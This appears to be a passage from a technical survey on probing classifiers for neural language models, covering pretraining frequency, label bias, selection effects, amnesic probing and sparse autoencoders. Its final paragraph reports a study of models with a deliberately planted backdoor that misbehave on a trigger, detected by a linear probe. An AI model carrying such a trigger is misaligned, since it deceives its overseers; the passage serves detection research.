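In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) measured how familiarity affects model behavior, without using probes. They chose two OLMo and two Pythia models because their pretraining text is public. For each test item, they counted how often each of its seven-token sequences occurred in that text. They sorted the counts into ten bands, from 1 for the rarest to 10 for the most common, and averaged the band numbers to get the item's popularity. An item with three sequences in bands 9, 7 and 2 would have a popularity of 6.

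Models did better on popular items in tests that require knowledge or reasoning as well as grammar, such as choosing a sensible way to use an object. The difference was up to 20 percent on one test of everyday physical knowledge. Popularity made little difference on the grammar tests, which were taken from BLiMP.

The team then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer in the pretraining text. The 7-billion-weight OLMo's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 70.8 to 54.0 percent. Its accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 89.7 to 76.0 percent, although changing the words should not change the agreement rule.

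Unfamiliarity may not explain all of that loss. A dictionary synonym can fit its sentence badly, and some verbs with similar meanings take different kinds of object. Another language model classified about 95 percent of a sample as unchanged in meaning, but this check did not cover whether the new sentences sounded natural. Exact memorization of the test items doesn't seem to explain the loss either, because Ruzzetti and colleagues found that standard measures of memorization did not predict which items the models got right.

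*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that pretraining frequency affects activations. It examines factual relations, such as the one between France and Paris. The more often the two terms had occurred together in pretraining, the more likely the model was to encode the relation linearly. If the same holds for grammar, a linear probe could do worse on rare combinations of words even if its own training and test sets don't overlap.

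If a model's pretraining text is public, a researcher could count how often word sequences from a probe's test sentences appear in it, then compare the probe's accuracy on sentences of similar difficulty whose sequences are common or rare in that text. This would help show whether a drop in accuracy on a new corpus comes from the probe or from the network's vectors.

Using a probe to detect pretraining overlap is harder. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) points out that a probe trained to separate text a model has seen from text it hasn't will use any other difference between the two sets. If the unseen text is newer, for example, the probe can succeed by recognizing its topics. A fair comparison needs two sets that nobody could distinguish using the text alone. In four such comparisons on Pythia models, Braun found no significant evidence that the activations distinguished pretraining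 text from text the developers had held out.

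## How probing favors the features the researcher looks for

If a researcher uses different target words for training and testing, balances the sentences and tests the probe on a new corpus, a high score is good evidence that something in the activations correlates with the labels. But the result is still biased toward the property the researcher was looking for, for reasons unrelated to train/test overlap. The labels limit what the probe can find, and training can settle on any direction that predicts them. Researchers also tend to report the best of many attempts, and the network may not use a property that a probe can read.

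### Labels chosen in advance

A probe can output only the labels in its training data, even if the network makes other distinctions. Belinkov's review lists the need to define the property beforehand as one of the method's limitations.

In a hypothetical example, a network groups words into people, things and actions, and has no general class of nouns. A researcher labels the people and things "noun" and the actions "verb". A linear probe can still score 100 percent if a flat boundary separates the actions from the other two groups. The score would look like evidence that the network represents nouns as a class, and would not show that people and things are as far apart in the network as things and actions.

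Researchers have probed ELMo for two sets of part-of-speech tags that divide words differently, the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank and the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies. Probes do well on both, which shows that both sets can be predicted from ELMo's activations. It doesn't show whether either set matches the categories the network itself uses.

### A direction that mixes features

Training a probe means searching for any direction that predicts the labels. If other features are correlated with the property, the probe may use them too, even when they can't raise its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

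In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, and the second is positive for subjects and negative for objects.

| Noun | Grammar | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plural subject | 1 | 1 |
| B | singular object | −1 | −1 |
| C | plural object | 3 | −1 |
| D | singular subject | −3 | 1 |

A probe for plurals that uses only the first number classifies all four nouns correctly, and the nouns closest to its boundary, A and B, are at a distance of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies all four correctly, but every noun is √2, or about 1.41, from its boundary. A max-margin classifier therefore uses the mixed direction. Being a subject is not associated with being plural across the four nouns. The classifier mixes the two features only because they happen to agree for A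 and B.

Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that a max-margin probe will give unrelated features some weight if those features separate the labels among the examples nearest the clean boundary. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the property has its own separate numbers in the activation and those numbers are enough for perfect accuracy. Under mild conditions, the result also applies to ordinary logistic regression, which approaches the max-margin boundary on separable data if training runs long enough.

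Both probes score 100 percent on similar data, so accuracy there can't reveal the mixture. The mixture can show up when the probe fails on a new corpus or when a researcher uses the direction to alter the network.

### The best of sixty probes

Suppose a network doesn't encode a certain yes-or-no property at all. A researcher trains five kinds of probe on each of its 12 layers and tests them on 400 sentences, half of them "yes". Every probe is only guessing, so its expected accuracy is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of

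√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The chance that a given probe scores 55 percent or more is about 2.6 percent. If the 60 probes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.974⁶⁰ ≈ 0.79.

The best of the 60 will score about 56 percent on average. A single probe would score that high by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so a researcher who reports only the best layer and probe can make the result look statistically significant even when the property is absent.

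Probes on neighboring layers give similar results, so choosing the best one inflates accuracy less than it would if the probes were independent. The inflation also shrinks with more test data. With 10,000 test sentences, the best of 60 probes that guess at random would average about 51 percent accuracy.

The remedy is to choose the layer and probe on separate validation data, then score only the selected probe on the test set. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed this procedure because choosing among many probes by test score could have misled them about which method was better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits. These steps remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if the validation and test data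 contain the same shortcut, because the search will then favor whichever probe uses it best.

### Tense and number that the task did not need

A network may also encode a property that its training task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) investigated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless for the task and then probing the network for it.

The task was natural language inference, in which the network decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The animals slept" follows from "The dogs slept all night". The sentence pairs came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. The three properties were the tense of the main verb, the grammatical number of the subject and the grammatical number of the direct object.

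For tense, the team kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past. Since every pair then had the same main tense, it couldn't help the network choose an answer. The team also made a set of 102,452 pairs with only singular subjects and another of 43,178 with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equal-sized samples from the full collection, where the property varied.

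One encoder added up a sentence's word vectors. The other three were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and used either their last state, the average of all states, or the highest value in each dimension. All four started from GloVe, a set of static vectors pretrained on other text. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units, trained and tested on Conneau and colleagues' sentence tasks, whose training and test sets share no target words.

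The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, first for encoders trained with the property varying and then for encoders trained with it held constant. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
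| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe still recovered tense about 80 percent of the time from encoders that didn't need it. These encoders also did about as well as the others or better on inference pairs with a constant property, which confirms that they didn't need the property to vary.

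Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors. When the team started the averaging LSTM from random word vectors instead and trained it on all the inference data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent on tense and from 76.5 to 67.7 percent on subject number. It would therefore be mostly wrong to attribute the higher scores to the inference task.

The team then repeated the controlled comparison with random starting vectors. The two kinds of training again gave similar scores, now about 61 to 64 percent for tense, 67 to 71 percent for subject number and 62 to 65 percent for object number. The team concluded that the encoders still captured properties that the task didn't require.

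A simpler explanation is that the encoders preserved which words were in the sentence. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, word counts alone did about as well on these probing tasks or better, because the other words in a sentence often indicate the answer. This explanation would weaken the claim that the encoders represented tense or number as such, but the main conclusion would hold, because a good probe score would still not show what the encoders' training task required.

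The training sets also weren't perfectly uniform. The team labeled sentences with an automatic parser, whose labels matched the original probing labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained among the past-tense pairs, and other verbs in a sentence could have any tense.

### A letter scattered at random

An artificial task avoids these problems. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to 30 letters long, and trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Then they inserted the letter *c* after the first letter of some strings, following one of four rules:

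- **Noise.** A random half of the strings contain *c*.
- **Uncorrelated.** The first string of a pair contains *c* if it begins with *a*, which by itself doesn't reveal the answer.
- **Partial.** Any string that begins with *a* contains *c*, so *c* gives some of the information needed.
- **Full.** Both strings contain *c* whenever the answer is "yes", so *c* gives the answer away.

Each version had 20,000 training pairs. No string appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, or in both the main-task and probing data. The probe predicted whether a string contained *c*.

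The probe detected the presence of *c* well above chance in all four versions, including the one with random noise. In that version, the presence of *c* was unrelated to the answer, so the network had encoded it incidentally. Encoders with fewer units kept less of this information but did the main task equally well. This makes sense because a large network has room for details it doesn't need, and nothing in particular forces it to discard them. Making the probe larger didn't consistently raise its accuracy.

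### Removing a property and watching the predictions

A researcher can test whether a network uses a property by altering how the network represents it. Belinkov describes an early study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model improved on sentences that tested subject–verb agreement, while its general performance changed little, so it was apparently using some of the information the probe had found.

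Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach and removed the property. They applied the following procedure to BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation.
3. Train another probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and continue until a new probe does at most one point better than the majority baseline.
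4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

For a probe with a single direction *w*, removal turns an activation *h* into

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*.

The new activation has no component along *w*, so that probe can learn nothing from it.

Any damage to the activations might make the predictions worse, so the team also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they attached the correct labels to the altered activations and retrained the output layer. If word prediction recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the worse predictions.

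The table gives their results for BERT when the input included the word it had to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94 percent of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
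| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that probes can detect but BERT doesn't seem to use at this layer. Probes identified them more than 80 percent of the time, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use it in earlier layers. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word, phrase boundaries mattered most in layers 5 to 7.

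Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09, with a *p*-value of 0.87). But the correlation depends on how one measures the probe's success. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy largely because their majority baseline is already 86.1 percent. If one measures success as the probe's lead over the majority baseline, its rank correlation with lost accuracy in the same table is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either relationship. The loss also depends on how many directions the procedure removes, so Elazar and colleagues cautioned against ranking the properties by importance.

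When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered its accuracy from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. After the removal, BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns or verbs, for example *rotate* instead of *and*. This is what one would expect if BERT had lost information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

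The layer where a probe does well may also differ from the layer where the property matters. When the word was unmasked in BERT's input, probes predicted the 12 tags with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing the tag information did the most damage at layer 11.

### What else the removal takes away

The four-noun example illustrates the objection to this method. Removing the mixed direction turns the activations of A and B into (0, 0), C into (2, −2) and D into (−2, 2). A classifier can still classify C as plural and D as singular, but A and B have lost the value that marked them as subject and object. If the network then did worse on a task that depends on subjects, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using plurals.

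Kumar and colleagues proved that the first removal can mix features in this way and that later steps can't undo it. With enough steps, the procedure can destroy everything in the activations. In experiments on four datasets, they removed a property correlated with a classifier's main task. The stronger the correlation, the more of the task's own features disappeared, until the classifier did no better than chance. Removal could do harm even when the classifier hadn't used the property.

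They named amnesic probing as one of the methods affected. Elazar and colleagues had warned that their probes might rely on correlated features and urged caution about causal conclusions. Their results for dependency labels were already doubtful, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations cut its accuracy from 94 percent to 12.3 percent. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8 percent.

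In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average activation of all the other classes from that class's average, then removes the resulting direction. It removes one direction per class, so 41 for dependency labels, compared with 779 for the repeated probes. LEACE also works in a single pass, and it provably removes all linear information about the property.

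The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see, followed by its accuracy after the removal of equally many random directions.

| Method | Dependency label | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses part of speech and dependency information to predict words, but the effects are much smaller. For dependency labels, the loss falls from 85 points to between 7 and 15.

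Gentler removal only partly answers the objection about correlated features. In the four-noun example, the plural and singular averages differ only in the first number, so mean projection would remove only grammatical number. But if most plural nouns in the data were subjects, the averages would also differ in the second number, and mean projection would remove part of the subject feature too.

A removal that doesn't hurt the network's performance is also hard to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the property or a nonlinear version that a linear method misses. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Another test, activation patching, takes the part of an activation that a probe uses, copies it from one input's activation into another's, and checks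 whether the output changes accordingly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, the researcher still has to choose the layer and word position to alter.

### Features found without labels

Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders avoid fixing the question at the start. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where the directions *d* are its features and the numbers *z* are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one activation. In the standard version, training minimizes

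‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term is the error of the approximation *x̂*, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Neither term refers to linguistic categories such as nouns or tenses, so the method could in principle find a distinction that no linguist has named.

People still decide how many features to allow, which ones to examine and what to call them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that identified Italian concepts almost perfectly, but its description, generated by a language model, was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

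They also tested whether autoencoders make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects ranging from grammaticality to whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. This step uses labels, so the result is an ordinary probe with the autoencoder's features as input.

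The comparison included five methods that worked directly on the activations, such as logistic regression and an MLP. With enough balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding autoencoder probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't meaningfully improve results when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Logistic regression did better on average than the autoencoder probes when some training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

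A feature that detects a phrase well can fail when the data changes. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on a French translation of the same text. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Another autoencoder feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammaticality judgments. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from a quarter of the original labels. On the sentences where they differed, this single feature matched the new judgments more often than logistic regression did, presumably because its direction hadn't been fitted to the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also locate suspicious labels, so finding the problem didn't require an autoencoder.

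Later autoencoders haven't changed these findings much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces one that outperforms the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tests, but only marginally on the same 113 datasets.

These comparisons favor probes in one respect, because they score an autoencoder by how well it recovers labels a researcher chose, which is what a probe is trained to do. They can't measure how many unlabeled features an autoencoder might discover.

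Artificial activations allow a fairer test, because the researcher knows every feature in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they trained recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so autoencoders are also biased, toward features that occur often. A researcher can train a probe to detect a rare feature, but only if someone has thought to label it.

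Probes do well on such data when labels are available. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent artificial features reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, all the feature directions stayed random, and the autoencoder learned only when to activate each feature. At one setting, the best single feature from this version predicted properties of texts with 70 percent accuracy, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder. These autoencoders had 73,728 features, so some were bound to line up with a given property by chance. Picking the best one resembles picking the best of 60 probes. Unlike with the probes, the match can be real and hold up on new text, but it still isn't evidence that the autoencoder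 discovered the property.

### Testing a named hypothesis

The main defense of probing is that researchers who fix a question in advance can get a negative answer. For example, a researcher can predict that a linear probe trained on one list of verbs will recognize the past tense of verbs on another list, and will do so better from layer 6 than from static vectors. The researcher has then specified the property, probe, layer and baseline, and any of several results would refute the prediction.

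Predictions that a probe will find a property sometimes fail. Bisazza and Tump's probes found no reliable trace of gender in their translation systems' word embeddings, and Li and Kim's probes could not detect an error one word before it occurred. When a researcher names a feature after looking at its strongest examples, the name hasn't yet passed a comparable test. The researcher still has to use it to predict how the feature will respond to new text. The name "living room" failed this test for French.

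This defense works only if the probe has a real chance of failing. A large MLP can succeed on almost any activations that preserve the words, which is why controls such as selectivity matter. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. That seems right when the question is whether a network uses some information, because it can hardly rely on information that its activations lack. But low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the information is absent, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns.

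For some purposes, it also doesn't matter whether the network uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues point out that when a second system takes the activations as input, their content matters regardless of how it got there. Detection is another such purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a deliberately planted fault that made them misbehave when their input contained a certain trigger. They built a linear detector by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector identified triggered misbehavior with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the misbehavior. According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, this worked because triggered and ordinary inputs produced very different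 activations, which many other directions would also have separated. The detector was useful, but its success doesn't show that the model represented its own behavior as dangerous.
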